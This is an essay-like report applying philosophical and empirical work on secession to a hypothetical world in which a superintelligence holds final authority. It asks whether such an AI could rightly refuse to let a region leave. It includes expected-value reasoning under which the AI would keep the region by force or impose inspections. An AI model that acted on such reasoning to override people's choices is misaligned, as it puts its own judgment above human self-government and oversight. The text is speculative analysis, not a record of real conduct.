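# Security objections to letting groups leave an AI-governed order

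## What is a right to secede, and what would it mean to leave an order governed by an AI?

Secession is the withdrawal of a group and the territory it lives on from the authority that governs it. Norway left its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905, but war followed when Croatia left Yugoslavia in the early 1990s. Governments have mostly resisted secession, and security has long been one of their reasons.

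Those reasons depend on the government having ordinary strength, with borders to defend and rivals to fear. Suppose the governing power were a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and that it acted on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Losing a region might not weaken it at all. But the region might later build dangerous weapons or a dangerous AI of its own, so the superintelligence might refuse to let it leave, or set terms so burdensome that leaving would hardly be worthwhile.

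There seems to be no literature on exactly this question. Tony Rost comes close in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), where he asks what happens to theories of legitimate government when the governor is far more intelligent than the governed. He reports that no established literature directly addresses even a limited governing role for a superintelligence. Philosophers of secession write about states, so any account of leaving an AI-governed order has to extend their arguments to a case they did not have in mind, and any step of that extension can fail.

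### An order with a superintelligence at the top

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes superintelligence as general artificial intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances across a very wide range of sectors. The paper assumes that superintelligence will arrive this century and does not try to show that this is likely. This report similarly assumes an AI-governed order, meaning a political order in which a superintelligence holds final authority and can enforce it everywhere.

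The usual word for a world of this kind, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligence that no other entity could threaten or thwart. It could also be much less visible than a large bureaucracy. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that people hardly notice day to day, while all sorts of independent groups pursue their own ends.

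Bostrom does not discuss secession, but his definition of a singleton implies that no region can become fully independent while the singleton lasts. If the singleton controls the allocation of territory, no region can leave without its permission, and no rebellion can succeed. Bostrom also remarks that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. By the same reasoning, a truly independent region on Earth would end the singleton. So if the order survives a departure, the superintelligence must still hold some power over the region that left. A superintelligence that could easily retake the region but chooses not to has arguably given up only the exercise of its authority. It might also keep a narrower and more explicit power, such as the power to inspect laboratories. Exit conditions, the limits or duties that a group must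 accept in order to leave, would be the terms of that retained power.

Bostrom's note also gives a reason to care whether anyone can leave. When a single state goes bad, some of its people may emigrate, other states may intervene, and more flourishing societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. None of these remedies works in a singleton that has gone bad. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself as a hedge. An independent region would presumably be a better hedge than one that is merely different, but its independence would also make it harder to control.

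### Governing by what people would want

A superintelligence with final authority needs a standard to govern by. The best-known proposal comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and chooses that box. In a sense Fred still wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of want a "volition". He proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI should then act where those idealized wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where idealized wishes don't agree, the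 AI should leave matters alone. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that stops a rogue machine from destroying everyone but does not meddle with pizza toppings.

A vote to secede fits awkwardly into such a scheme, because a vote records what people decide. The superintelligence might conclude that the voters would have stayed had they understood more, or equally that they would have left by a wider margin. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of reasoning almost entirely between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a vastly more capable helper, which would not be kind to Fred if it granted him a fatal wish just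 because he insisted. Much depends on whether leaving an AI-governed order is more like choosing a box or making the fatal wish, and people who disagree about secession will probably disagree about that too.

It also matters whose wishes are counted. Yudkowsky's scheme counts those of all humanity, and if people's idealized wishes were that no such system should run, it would replace itself or shut down for everyone at once. A region that alone wanted to leave would be a small part of the total, and its fate would depend on how strongly everyone else objected. Yudkowsky does want the AI to be slow to act on a "yes" and to listen carefully for a "no", but this does not clearly favor the region, because other people's fears about its leaving amount to a "no" just as its vote to leave does.

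The imagined order differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's proposal because it assumes that somebody got coherent extrapolated volition right and that it then continued to govern. Yudkowsky offered it as a starting point, a way of asking people what arrangement they would want, and tried not to treat it as a picture of the actual future. Arbital adds that it is far too difficult a target for anyone's first attempt at a powerful AI.

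Even on those generous terms, people might have a reason to leave other than bad treatment. Rost considers a much more constrained arrangement, in which the superintelligence has a limited mandate, humans can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He still finds that it fails four of his six tests for structural reasons. One of the four is the test of non-domination, which he takes from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, people are unfree when some agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if the agent is benevolent and never uses that capacity. A superintelligence that is far more capable than its overseers has that capacity whatever institutions surround it. An order without Rost's limits would presumably do worse on the same test.

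### What a seceding group takes, and what it may claim

Secession differs from emigration, as the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer stressed, because it takes away part of the territory that a state claims, and with it the authority to make and enforce law there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, the main survey of the philosophical debate, distinguishes the classic case, in which a group sets up a new state and leaves a reduced "remainder state" behind, from several related cases. A region may secede to join a neighbour, two halves of a country may agree to part, as in Czechoslovakia, or a federation may expel a member, as Malaysia expelled Singapore. Where one authority covers the whole world, there is no neighbour to join, so leaving an AI-governed order (exit, for short) would normally take the classic form. The remainder would then be everyone and everything still under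 the superintelligence.

Secession is consensual when the state agrees to it or the constitution provides for it, and unilateral otherwise. Norway's was consensual in the end. Canada's Supreme Court has set out a consensual route for Quebec, in which the federal government would have to negotiate in good faith if a substantial majority voted to leave on a clearly stated question. A few constitutions explicitly grant a right to secede; Ethiopia's requires two supermajorities and a waiting period. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opposed such clauses because, he argued, minorities would use the threat of leaving to veto majority decisions. The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that high enough hurdles would weaken the threat, and that some groups may join a union only if they know they can leave. That last point also applies to an AI-governed order, because many people would be nervous about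 joining one.

If a superintelligent singleton can block any departure, a region can leave only if the singleton permits it or at least chooses not to stop it. Unilateral secession still raises the moral question of whether the singleton would wrong a region by preventing it from leaving.

A right to secede can be either a liberty or a claim-right. A group with a liberty to secede does nothing wrong by seceding, but others may do nothing wrong by stopping it. A claim-right is stronger because it puts others, including the state that loses the territory, under a duty not to interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers writing about secession rarely draw this distinction explicitly, and an argument that establishes only the liberty can be mistaken for one that establishes the claim-right. A liberty alone has some value against human opponents, since the group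 may be strong enough to leave despite them, but it has almost none against a superintelligence. A group that wants more than permission to leave an AI-governed order therefore needs a claim-right.

Claim-rights can also be absolute or pro tanto. An absolute right to secede would bind others whatever the consequences, including war, which the encyclopedia describes as implausible. A pro tanto right holds unless a weightier consideration defeats it, so anyone who wants to block the secession must show what defeats the right. A risk of catastrophe is the obvious candidate, though philosophers disagree over whether such a risk outweighs the right or prevents it from existing.

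### Who has the right

Under remedial theories, of which Buchanan's is the most prominent, a group has a right to secede only as a last resort against grave and persistent injustice. His list of injustices includes large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation and persistent breaches of agreements on self-government within the state. A superintelligence that faithfully served people's idealized values would presumably commit none of these. Since the list also omits domination in Pettit's sense, a well-run AI-governed order might never give anyone a remedial right to leave.

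Plebiscitary theories, also called choice theories, do not require a group to have suffered injustice before it secedes. *Choice Theories of Secession* (Speetzen and Wellman 2016) defines them as holding that some groups may secede at their own discretion. In Wellman's version, a majority in the territory must vote to leave, the group must be willing and able to run a well-functioning state, and the remaining state must still be able to function. Wellman thinks a state's claim to territory rests on the job it does in governing it, so the claim lapses once the residents can do that job and prefer to. They need not do it as well as the present government, so a group could have the right to leave even if a superintelligence would govern it better.

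Ascriptivist theories give the right to secede to groups, usually nations or peoples, whose membership doesn't depend on choice. David Miller cautiously writes of a "strong claim" to statehood. Critics point out that nearly every state contains more than one nation and that nations often claim the same land. No one knows how far national identities would survive under a superintelligence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no existing theory gives enough weight to the risks of secession, and security objections are about risk.

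### Three objections and one region

The objection from vulnerability is that a departing group takes people, land and resources that the remainder needs to defend itself and keep functioning. The objection from anarchy is that an authority anyone may leave at will is hardly an authority, and that each departure invites another by a smaller group, until nobody can keep the peace. The objection from rival capability is that a departed group might build AI or weapons that could do catastrophic harm to others or challenge the governing AI. This worry is greater if superintelligence leads to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build, which Bostrom and colleagues think possible.

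Imagine a region of two million people inside an AI-governed order. In a fair referendum, 70% of the voters choose to leave. They would rather govern themselves, though they accept that they will probably do it less well than the superintelligence does, and they do not claim that it has treated them unjustly. They would keep the region's power plants, a biology laboratory and a modest data centre.

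The region has no claim-right under a remedial theory, since it alleges no injustice. Under Wellman's theory, it has one if it can govern itself decently and the rest of the order can manage without it. An ascriptivist would first ask whether these two million residents are a people or merely live near one another. The residents might instead describe themselves as a permanent minority, a group whose most basic values the order will never adopt, however often they argue for them. According to the encyclopedia, that idea has considerable plausibility, but nobody has yet developed it into a full theory of secession.

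The 70% is a comfortable majority, though it might not meet a constitutional supermajority requirement. If the vote reflects the whole population, about 600,000 residents would rather stay, and they would lose the superintelligence's protection against their will. A theory of secession should address what happens to them, and the encyclopedia mentions dual citizenship and compensation as possibilities. Dual citizenship would be peculiar here, because if the superintelligence still owed protection to nearly a third of the residents, it would have a standing reason to act inside a territory it had supposedly given up.

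The region's assets raise a different problem. Wellman's theory requires the region to be able to run a modern state, and it could hardly claim to be able to do so without the power plants, the laboratory and the data centre. But a laboratory that can make vaccines for two million people can probably also work with dangerous pathogens, and a data centre that runs hospitals and tax records can also run other programs.

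## Does a departing region weaken those it leaves, and could it weaken a superintelligence?

If the region leaves with its power plants, laboratory and data centre, everyone else loses them. An ordinary government would also worry that the new state might use those assets against it, or that a third country might take advantage of its weakness. Ahsan Butt (2017), in *Secession and Security*, argues that this fear largely determines whether governments negotiate with separatists or fight them. He faults other scholars for looking mostly at domestic politics.

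### From a shift in power to a war

Butt sets out the theory in a chapter called *An External Security Theory of Secessionist Conflict*. A group that acquires a state can raise an army, collect taxes, make trade agreements and join international organizations, and its numbers may grow as members return from abroad. The old state loses land and people, which weakens it against both its existing rivals and the region that left. India's advantage over Pakistan in material capabilities rose from 4.6:1 to 6.7:1 between 1970 and 1972, as Pakistan lost its eastern half.

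The new state may sincerely promise never to exploit its new strength, but it will still have that strength if it later changes its mind, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why wars happen. Two governments could usually avoid a war by agreeing in advance to whatever division of territory it would have produced. But if the agreement makes one side stronger, that side can later demand more. The other side, foreseeing this, may prefer to fight while its chances are good. Butt thinks governments resist regional autonomy for much the same reason, since a regional government with its own money and officials is better placed to press for independence.

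In Butt's theory, a government expects a future war if its part of the world has a history of war, or if the separatists' identity is opposed to the one on which the state rests. By "opposed" he means that the two compete on the same dimension, as when a state defines its nation by race and a racial minority wants to leave. Either condition is enough to make the government use force, and it uses more force the more help the separatists get, or seem to get, from the state's rivals. The government arrests separatist leaders and bans rallies when the separatists get little outside help, but it may turn to mass killing when they get a great deal, partly because they are harder to beat and partly because the government's leaders and soldiers feel betrayed.

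The fear has some basis. Ethiopia's government accepted Eritrea's independence in 1993, after Eritreans voted overwhelmingly for it, and observers expected the two countries to live in peace. Five years later they began a two-year war over their border, in which between 70,000 and 200,000 people died.

### Pakistan, Norway and Czechoslovakia

Butt counts 163 movements for independence or substantial autonomy since 1946, of which 75 led to full-scale war. In the book's introduction, *Ins and Outs of Separatist War*, he points out that the same government often fights one movement and bargains with another. Of the 33 states that faced several movements, 19 used violence against some and not others. This is hard to explain by something that hardly changes, such as the number of ethnic groups in a country. He therefore compares movements within one country over a short period, and traces the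 decisions through diplomatic archives and more than 110 interviews. He adds some extreme cases, including two of the century's few entirely peaceful separations. The method is good for finding out what leaders were thinking, but it can't show how often fear of future war is the deciding factor, because he studied few cases and chose them for their contrasts.

Pakistan in 1971 is Butt's most violent case from after 1946. A thousand miles of Indian territory separated the country's two halves, and the Bengalis of the east made up 56% of the population. In the 1970 election their main party, the Awami League, won a majority in the National Assembly on a platform of greater autonomy. The military government postponed the assembly, negotiations failed, and on 25 March 1971 the army attacked universities, newspaper offices and whole villages in the east. Estimates of the dead over the next nine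 months run from 34,000, a Pakistani commander's figure, to more than 3 million. Butt thinks at least 1 million is likely and calls the killing genocide.

Butt argues that the violence was on this scale because of India. Pakistan's leaders believed from the start that the Bengali movement was working closely with India, their great rival, although some of their own local officials told them it was not. India began giving the rebels military support in May, after the crackdown had started. By December the east had become independent Bangladesh, so the army had helped cause the loss it set out to prevent. Two years later Pakistan used far less violence against separatists in Balochistan, who had only moderate backing from Afghanistan.

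Norway, by contrast, separated from Sweden peacefully. Burch (2005), in *Norway and 1905*, recounts how the Norwegian parliament voted on 7 June to dissolve the union, a plebiscite that summer confirmed the decision, and talks at Karlstad averted a war. Both countries had made extensive preparations to fight, according to *War or peace*, an article for the centenary of the separation. Butt's chapter *Peaceful and Violent Separatism in North America, Europe, and the Middle East* explains that they avoided war because Scandinavia was unusually peaceful and because Norway agreed to destroy its border forts and accept a demilitarized zone, after which Sweden ruled out force.

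Czechoslovakia split peacefully in 1993. The Soviet Union had collapsed and the Cold War was over, so the Czechs had no dangerous neighbour. They had little reason to fear the Slovaks either, since the two peoples had not fought each other even when they were technically on opposite sides in the Second World War. The Czechs also kept most of the army's equipment. This lack of danger made the split possible, but the Czechs also seem to have had an economic motive. Butt adds that Czech leaders were glad to see Slovakia go because they expected it to slow down their market reforms.

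Domestic politics can explain a good deal of this without Butt's theory. In a review of the book, Yunas Samad (2018) calls its thesis overstated and argues that it begins its account of each conflict too late, after the central government has already failed to accommodate a minority. In Pakistan, the Bengalis had just won the right to govern the whole country, so politicians and officers in the west stood to lose power whether or not the east left. Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, whose party had won in the west, threatened to break the legs of any member who attended the new assembly. Samad sees him as a veto actor, someone able to block a settlement, who worked with the army and the bureaucracy. In Sweden, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Swedish workers protest, threaten general strike and mutiny to prevent war*, the Social Democrats publicly supported Norwegian independence,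 and the government risked having to fight its own workers as well as the Norwegians.

It is also unclear whether the peaceful cases are secessions. Duerr (2009), in *Peaceful and Mutual Parliamentary Dissolution*, treats both Czechoslovakia's split and Norway's separation from Sweden as dissolutions, which he says are driven by elites after a constitutional crisis and differ in kind from secession. That seems right for Czechoslovakia, where the leaders on both sides were content to part, but less so for Norway, where Sweden prepared for war and the public voted on the separation.

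Domestic politics is probably the better explanation for how the crisis in Pakistan began. Butt's theory better explains why the army was so much more brutal in Bengal than in Balochistan. Samad objects, however, that nobody saw the tiny Baloch population as a serious threat, so the two movements differed in more than their foreign backing. Butt concedes that Israel's response to the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000, was harsher than his theory predicts. Fear of future war seems to be one strong reason governments refuse secession, but in some cases it may not be the main one.

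### When fighting pays

An invented example shows how little fear it takes for a government to fight a departing region. Suppose the government values everything it holds at 100, including 20 for the region. If it fights now, it keeps the region with probability 0.9, and the war reduces the total by 20 whether it wins or loses. Its expected value from fighting is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 − 20 = 78.

If the government lets the region go, it keeps 80 and avoids the war. But it may later lose a war against the region or against a rival that has noticed its weakness. If the probability of that defeat is q and it would reduce the 80 by 30, the government can expect 80 − 30q. Letting go is better by 2 when q is zero, but fighting is better once 30q exceeds 2, which happens when q is above about 7%.

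This calculation leaves out the chance that a government that fights now and fails will still face the later war. If each failed war carries the same later risk, the threshold rises only to about 7.4%, so a government that thinks lasting peace is 90% likely will still fight.

This calculation helps predict what governments do, but it does not justify their actions. At a q of 10%, nine out of ten such wars would prevent nothing. The calculation also counts only the government's gains and losses, leaving out deaths in the region and its people's wish to leave. At that level of risk, fighting beats conceding by only 1, so conceding would be the better choice if the harm to the region's people were counted at more than 1.

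The same reasoning can support monstrous conclusions. Enver Pasha, an Ottoman leader, argued that an Armenian state of five or six hundred thousand people would grow to millions and become a worse enemy than Russia, so the empire had to prevent even the smallest one. Butt reports this as evidence of how leaders think and does not endorse it. He suggests that outside powers should guarantee the security of a state that faces secession, on condition that it treats the minority well. In an interview republished by the Schar School, he admits that such recommendations belong largely to "a make-believe world".

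### How much weakening is too much?

Some philosophers have tried to say when vulnerability gives a state a good reason to refuse secession, and not just a motive. Harry Beran's *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984) defends a broad right to leave by majority vote but makes an exception for territory that is militarily essential to the existing state. The scope of that exception depends on what counts as essential. A harbour might be essential only while a hostile fleet is nearby, though it would still be useful afterwards.

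Wellman's condition is that the remaining state must still be able to function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes to mean securing basic rights and justice, keeping order and providing essential infrastructure. That list omits military defence, but a state that cannot stop an invasion will not secure rights for long, so the condition presumably covers a version of Beran's exception too. If the region is rich and the remaining state depends on its resources, Wellman would let the region leave provided it keeps sharing some of them.

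Neither principle would justify most of the refusals that Butt describes. Pakistan lost more than half its people in 1971 and was badly weakened against India, but it still functioned as a state and was fighting another separatist movement within two years. A state can become much weaker and still do its job. If Wellman is right, the loss of power alone does not entitle it to keep people who want to leave and can govern themselves.

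The commitment problem reappears when the remaining state depends on the region's resources. Wellman compares a rich region to a wealthy spouse, who may divorce a poorer one but must keep paying support. The encyclopedia's objection is that no international body can make an independent country share its wealth the way a court can make a divorced spouse pay. Once it has left, the region has little incentive to keep paying.

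### A governor without rivals

Butt and Wellman wrote about states, so applying their arguments to a superintelligence is an inference. In some ways a superintelligence fits Butt's theory better than any state does. He assumes a central power that is stronger than the separatists, looks ahead and acts as a single agent, though he admits that real governments are often divided. But his theory applies only if something could threaten that power.

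A superintelligence that holds final authority everywhere has no outside rival to exploit its losses, so the half of the theory about rivals does not apply. The loss itself would also be small. The region has a modest data centre and two million people, about one in 4,000 of the world's population, whereas Pakistan lost more than half of its population. Beran's exception might apply if the region held something the order needed, such as the only factories for its most advanced chips. Even then, a superintelligence could probably build replacements elsewhere, which would be a reason to delay the region's departure until they were ready. The result could be different if many regions left, but that is an objection about precedent.

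The people who remain are more vulnerable to a region's departure than the superintelligence is. A town across the new border might depend on the region's power plants, for example. Wellman compares secession with divorce, but states lack the enforcement that a divorce court provides. In an AI-governed order, the superintelligence could provide it by making the region keep an agreement to sell electricity. The region might reasonably object that the superintelligence would be both a party to the separation and the enforcer of its terms.

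Butt's other source of fear, an opposed identity, does apply here. A group that leaves because it refuses to live under an AI defines itself against the order's central feature, and Butt's theory would class it as a likely future enemy even in a peaceful world. A group that leaves to follow its own religious law need not define itself against the superintelligence at all. The region of two million, whose people simply prefer to govern themselves, is somewhere in between. A superintelligence should be careful about treating such a preference as a sign of hostility, as Pakistan's leaders did when they took a Bengali demand for autonomy as proof of an Indian plot.

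A lack of rivals removes a restraint on a superintelligence as well as a danger to it. In the numerical example, when the later risk was low, only the losses from war made letting the region go attractive. A superintelligence would be almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing in the fighting. If it made the same calculation as the government, it could expect nearly 100 from keeping the region by force and at most 80 from letting it go, so it would keep the region even if q were zero.

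However, the region's 20 was its value to the government that ruled it. A superintelligence that acts on everyone's idealized values has to count the residents too, and it has no reason to treat the region as lost just because it no longer governs there. The region's power plants, for example, would still light people's homes. Without that 20, the only remaining argument for refusal is that it might prevent a future harm.

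That does not make refusal unlikely, because the superintelligence would lose so little by using force. If the harm is still 30 and the loss from using force is only 0.1, it should refuse whenever q is above a third of one percent. If the harm is a global catastrophe, a much smaller chance would be enough. If the harm is 30 but the superintelligence also counts the loss to residents from staying against their will, and puts this at 3, the threshold rises to about 10%. So the result depends largely on how much the superintelligence thinks self-government is worth to the people who want it, which its military strength does not affect.

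A superintelligence can also let the region go and act later if a danger appears, which weaker powers often can't do. The government in the example has to fight early because it expects a stronger opponent later, but a superintelligence that stays far ahead of the region can wait. If stopping the region would be as easy next year as it is today, waiting is better, because the superintelligence would then use force only against a region that had become dangerous. At a q of 10%, that means using force against one departing region in ten instead of all ten. The case for acting early holds only where the harm could come before the superintelligence noticed it or could respond. A pathogen from the region's laboratory is a more plausible example of such a harm than an army, which takes time to build and is hard to hide.

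A superintelligence might even be able to remove the commitment problem. Butt's governments cannot know their rivals' intentions, and they have nobody to turn to when a rival breaks a promise. If a superintelligence could reliably see what the laboratory and the data centre were doing, and could stop a violation in time, the region would gain nothing by breaking its word. The superintelligence would not need to know what the residents intended. Knowing would not be enough anyway, because people who vote to leave in good faith cannot guarantee what their grandchildren will do. For the same reason, a single inspection on independence day would not be enough, and the checks would have to continue for as long as the danger did.

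The region also couldn't be sure that the superintelligence would keep an agreement. Butt discusses a theory, which he doubts, that separatists distrust offers from governments in which very few factions can block a change of policy. In an AI-governed order, nobody outside the superintelligence could block one. When Norway gave up its border forts, it still had an army, and Sweden would have faced a damaging war and trouble at home if it had gone back on the agreement. The region could hand over all its weapons and still have no way to deter the superintelligence from going back on its word.

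## Does letting one group leave lead to anarchy or to a chain of departures?

A superintelligence would lose little from a single departure, but a governor that lets one region leave has to consider that others might follow. Abraham Lincoln made this worry central to his case against secession in 1861, after seven Southern states had declared they were leaving the United States.

### Lincoln's argument

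Lincoln, in his *First Inaugural Address*, began with questions that the Constitution did not expressly answer, such as whether Congress could prohibit slavery in the territories. Set out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A constitution leaves some questions open, and citizens divide over them into a majority and a minority.
2. When they divide, one side must acquiesce or the government must cease.
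3. A minority that secedes to avoid acquiescing acts on the rule that an outvoted group may leave.
4. The state it founds will have outvoted groups of its own, and the same rule will let them leave in turn.
5. No government can last under such a rule.

Lincoln concluded that secession is in essence anarchy. The National Park Service's *Secession Equals Anarchy* quotes his July 1861 message to Congress, in which he called the principle of secession "one of disintegration".

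History gives some support to step 4, the claim that new states inherit the problem. When Virginia seceded, its western counties broke away and joined the Union as West Virginia. *SDM*, a dataset of movements for autonomy or independence (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel 2018), lists five such movements in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s and 68 in 1991. Many continued against the governments of the successor states, and Russia alone had 29 in 2012. But the worldwide number has been roughly stable since the early 1990s, and the Soviet successor states have not kept dividing indefinitely, although several fought wars to prevent it.

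Step 3 is easier to attack, because people who secede need not be acting on such a broad rule. Under Buchanan's remedial theory, a minority inside the new state may leave only if that state also does it a grave injustice, and merely losing a vote is not an injustice. Lincoln came close to this view in the same speech. He allowed that a majority might give a minority a moral justification for revolution by taking away a plainly written constitutional right, but he denied that this had happened. A remedial right therefore stops the chain of departures, but it would not let the imagined region of two million leave, because that region alleges no injustice.

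Harry Beran accepts that a right to secede can be used repeatedly. In his theory, a group that wants to secede must let groups inside it secede on the same terms where that is practically possible, and refusing counts against its own claim. The Swiss did something similar within their federation in the 1970s. After a majority in the Jura districts voted to leave the canton of Bern, three southern districts voted to stay, and communes along the new boundary then chose which side to join.

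Suppose 400,000 of the region's people live in a northern district where 60% want to remain under the superintelligence. If the district stays, support for leaving in the rest of the region rises from 70% to 77.5%. The number of people on the side they voted against falls from 600,000 to 520,000, because 240,000 northerners now get the result they wanted and 160,000 no longer do. Further votes could reduce the number again, though by smaller amounts and with a more awkward border each time. Lincoln expected repeated secession to ruin the new state. On Beran's terms, the secessions can end once each district's majority is where it wants to be, provided that people don't keep changing their minds.

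Wellman argues that a chain of departures would run out of groups able to continue it. Critics of his theory worry that a bare majority vote would permit secession by smaller and smaller groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that groups with fewer people and resources are less likely to pass his test of being able to run a state.

That limit depends on technology and on the outside world. According to the encyclopedia, small states have already become more feasible as trade barriers have fallen and the fear of annexation has declined. Advanced AI could make much smaller states feasible. If running a decent state took a million people, a world of eight billion could contain at most 8,000 states, but if software let a town of 10,000 do it, the limit would be 800,000. Wellman's theory gives the region its best claim, but the theory's protection against a chain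 of departures also seems the least likely to survive in a world with a superintelligence.

### Two kinds of anarchy

Lincoln used "anarchy" to mean the collapse of authority inside a political unit, when no decision binds the people who dislike it. Scholars of international relations use the word to mean the lack of a common judge over several units, each of which may be orderly at home. Sweden and Norway were in this second condition after 1905. Neither had fallen into disorder, but no court had authority over both.

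An AI-governed order could probably let one group leave and still govern everyone else. Step 2 of Lincoln's argument, that government ceases unless one side acquiesces, is true of human governments because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who mostly go along with them. By assumption, a superintelligence can enforce its decisions everywhere without that help.

This would hardly have reassured Lincoln. He thought that rejecting majority rule leads to anarchy or despotism, but the majority he defended was restrained by constitutional checks and changed easily with public opinion. A superintelligence that acts on idealized values does not answer to opinion in that way. By his argument, a minority should accept defeat because it belongs to a self-governing people and may win next time. That reasoning gives it much less reason to accept the decisions of a governor whom no vote can replace.

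Authority is more likely to collapse inside the departing region. Its new government would be run by humans and would need people's cooperation, but 30% of the region's voters would have opposed its creation. If it failed, there might be nobody in charge of the biology laboratory. This risk is a good reason to ask, before a region leaves, whether it can govern itself, as Wellman already does in his theory.

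Exit would more clearly produce anarchy in the international sense, and mainly among the departed groups. A region that quarrelled with the superintelligence about a river would have no neutral court to go to, but it would be too weak to put up a serious fight. Two departed regions could fight each other on fairly equal terms. If ten regions leave, there are 45 pairs that might come into conflict, and if fifty leave, there are 1,225. The superintelligence could judge these disputes without being a party to them, but a region that had to accept its rulings would not be fully independent.

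After leaving, the regions would also have to bargain with the superintelligence that had governed them. *E Uno Plures*, a proposal for negotiated separation as a remedy for political polarization, says that separation replaces negotiation over domestic law with negotiation over treaties, and acknowledges that relative bargaining power will affect the outcome. That may be tolerable between two halves of a divided country, which may be close enough in strength, but a region negotiating with a superintelligence has almost no bargaining power except its claim to fair treatment.

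### Leaving as a threat

A right to secede can change politics even if nobody uses it. In *Constitutionalism and Secession*, Sunstein (1991) argued against putting such a right in a constitution, at a time when the Soviet constitution guaranteed one. He thought a constitution should push citizens to do the hard work of democratic politics, which means arguing from principle and trying again after a defeat. A minority with a right to leave can skip that work by leaving when it loses, or by threatening to leave to make the majority back down. Sunstein expected such a right to increase factional conflict and blackmail, and to make everyday decisions more dangerous because any of them might end the union.

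Someone can accept the moral case for secession and still raise this objection. Wellman (2009), in *Political Coercion and Exploitation*, attributes it to the most sophisticated critics of his kind of theory, who say that institutions should not protect a right to secede, however compelling the case for self-determination is.

A region may get its way by threatening to secede even if it does not want independence, as long as it can seem angry enough to leave. Suppose the region dislikes a policy that is worth 5 to the rest of the country, which would lose 15 if the region left. If the others think the region will secede over the policy with probability x, they expect to lose 15x by keeping it. When x is above one third, that loss is greater than 5, so they do better to drop the policy.

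Buchanan's 1991 reply is to make the right hard to use. He compares it to the power to amend the United States Constitution, which needs a supermajority in Congress and another among the states. A right to secede could require supermajorities and a waiting period, as Ethiopia's does. In the example, if these requirements reduced the chance of departure to one in ten, the others would expect to lose only 1.5 and could keep their policy. A group with a deep and lasting disagreement could still leave, because its support for leaving would be more likely to outlast the delay than anger over one lost vote.

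These hurdles can let a minority block independence. The region's 70% would meet a two-thirds requirement but not a three-quarters one, which would give the other 30% a veto. The veto Sunstein describes would then belong to the minority in the region instead of the minority in the country. Scholars have mostly sided with Sunstein, according to Leventoglu and colleagues, who challenge that consensus.

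A superintelligence would be hard to blackmail in the ordinary way, since it would lose little itself if a region left. In the example, the 15 would be close to zero. But if it cares about the 600,000 residents who want its protection, the region's leaders could threaten to take them out of its care unless it met some unrelated demand. The superintelligence could respond by letting unwilling residents or districts stay and refusing to bargain over anything except the terms of departure. It might also be good at recognizing a bluff. A waiting period would still be useful, mainly to protect the residents from a decision they would soon regret.

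### What happens after a government gives way

Governments often say that if they give in to one group of separatists, they will soon face others. Toft has argued that states with many ethnic groups fight over territory partly because they fear setting a precedent. Her later paper, *Self Determination Secession and Civil War* (2012), attributes about half of all civil wars since 1990 to ethnic groups seeking autonomy or statehood, and counts 22 secessionist wars ongoing at the end of 2009.

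Barbara Walter has developed that idea furthest. She borrows it from the economics of a firm that cuts prices to drive out a new competitor, losing money now so that others won't try. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) examines separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were less likely to accommodate one challenger when the country had many ethnic groups and the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. *Reputation and Civil War* (Walter 2009) adds laboratory experiments on undergraduates and case studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. She argues that the Indonesian government fought in East Timor and Aceh to show the country's other minorities how much they would suffer if they tried to secede.

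These are two separate claims, one about why governments refuse and the other about whether refusal works. Later studies have challenged both.

Sambanis and colleagues used better data to test Walter's claim that governments refuse because they expect more challengers later. Earlier datasets, including the one she built on, had too large a share of violent and highly mobilized movements. Theirs covers 464 movements in 120 countries from 1945 to 2012, more than twice as many as before, and only 150 of them turned violent. They recorded how governments responded to a random sample of 106 movements and found no support for Walter's claim. Butt's cases of the same government fighting some separatists and bargaining with others also count against it.

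Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, examined whether territorial concessions worldwide between 1989 and 2004 led to new separatist conflicts, either by inspiring other groups or by making the government look weak. She found no evidence that they did, within the country or across its borders. But her dissertation, *Neighbors at Risk*, found that when an ethnic group is involved in a conflict in one country, ethnic conflict becomes more likely in a neighbouring country where the same group lives. A government that refuses a concession and goes to war to deter other groups may therefore make conflict in neighbouring countries more likely.

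Stephen Saideman's *Testing the International and Domestic Determinants of Separatism* compares rival views of separatism to two diseases. If separatism is like a common cold, groups catch it from one another, so other states have a reason to fight it wherever it appears. If it is like cancer, outside events matter less than conditions inside each country, and stopping one group abroad does little for other states.

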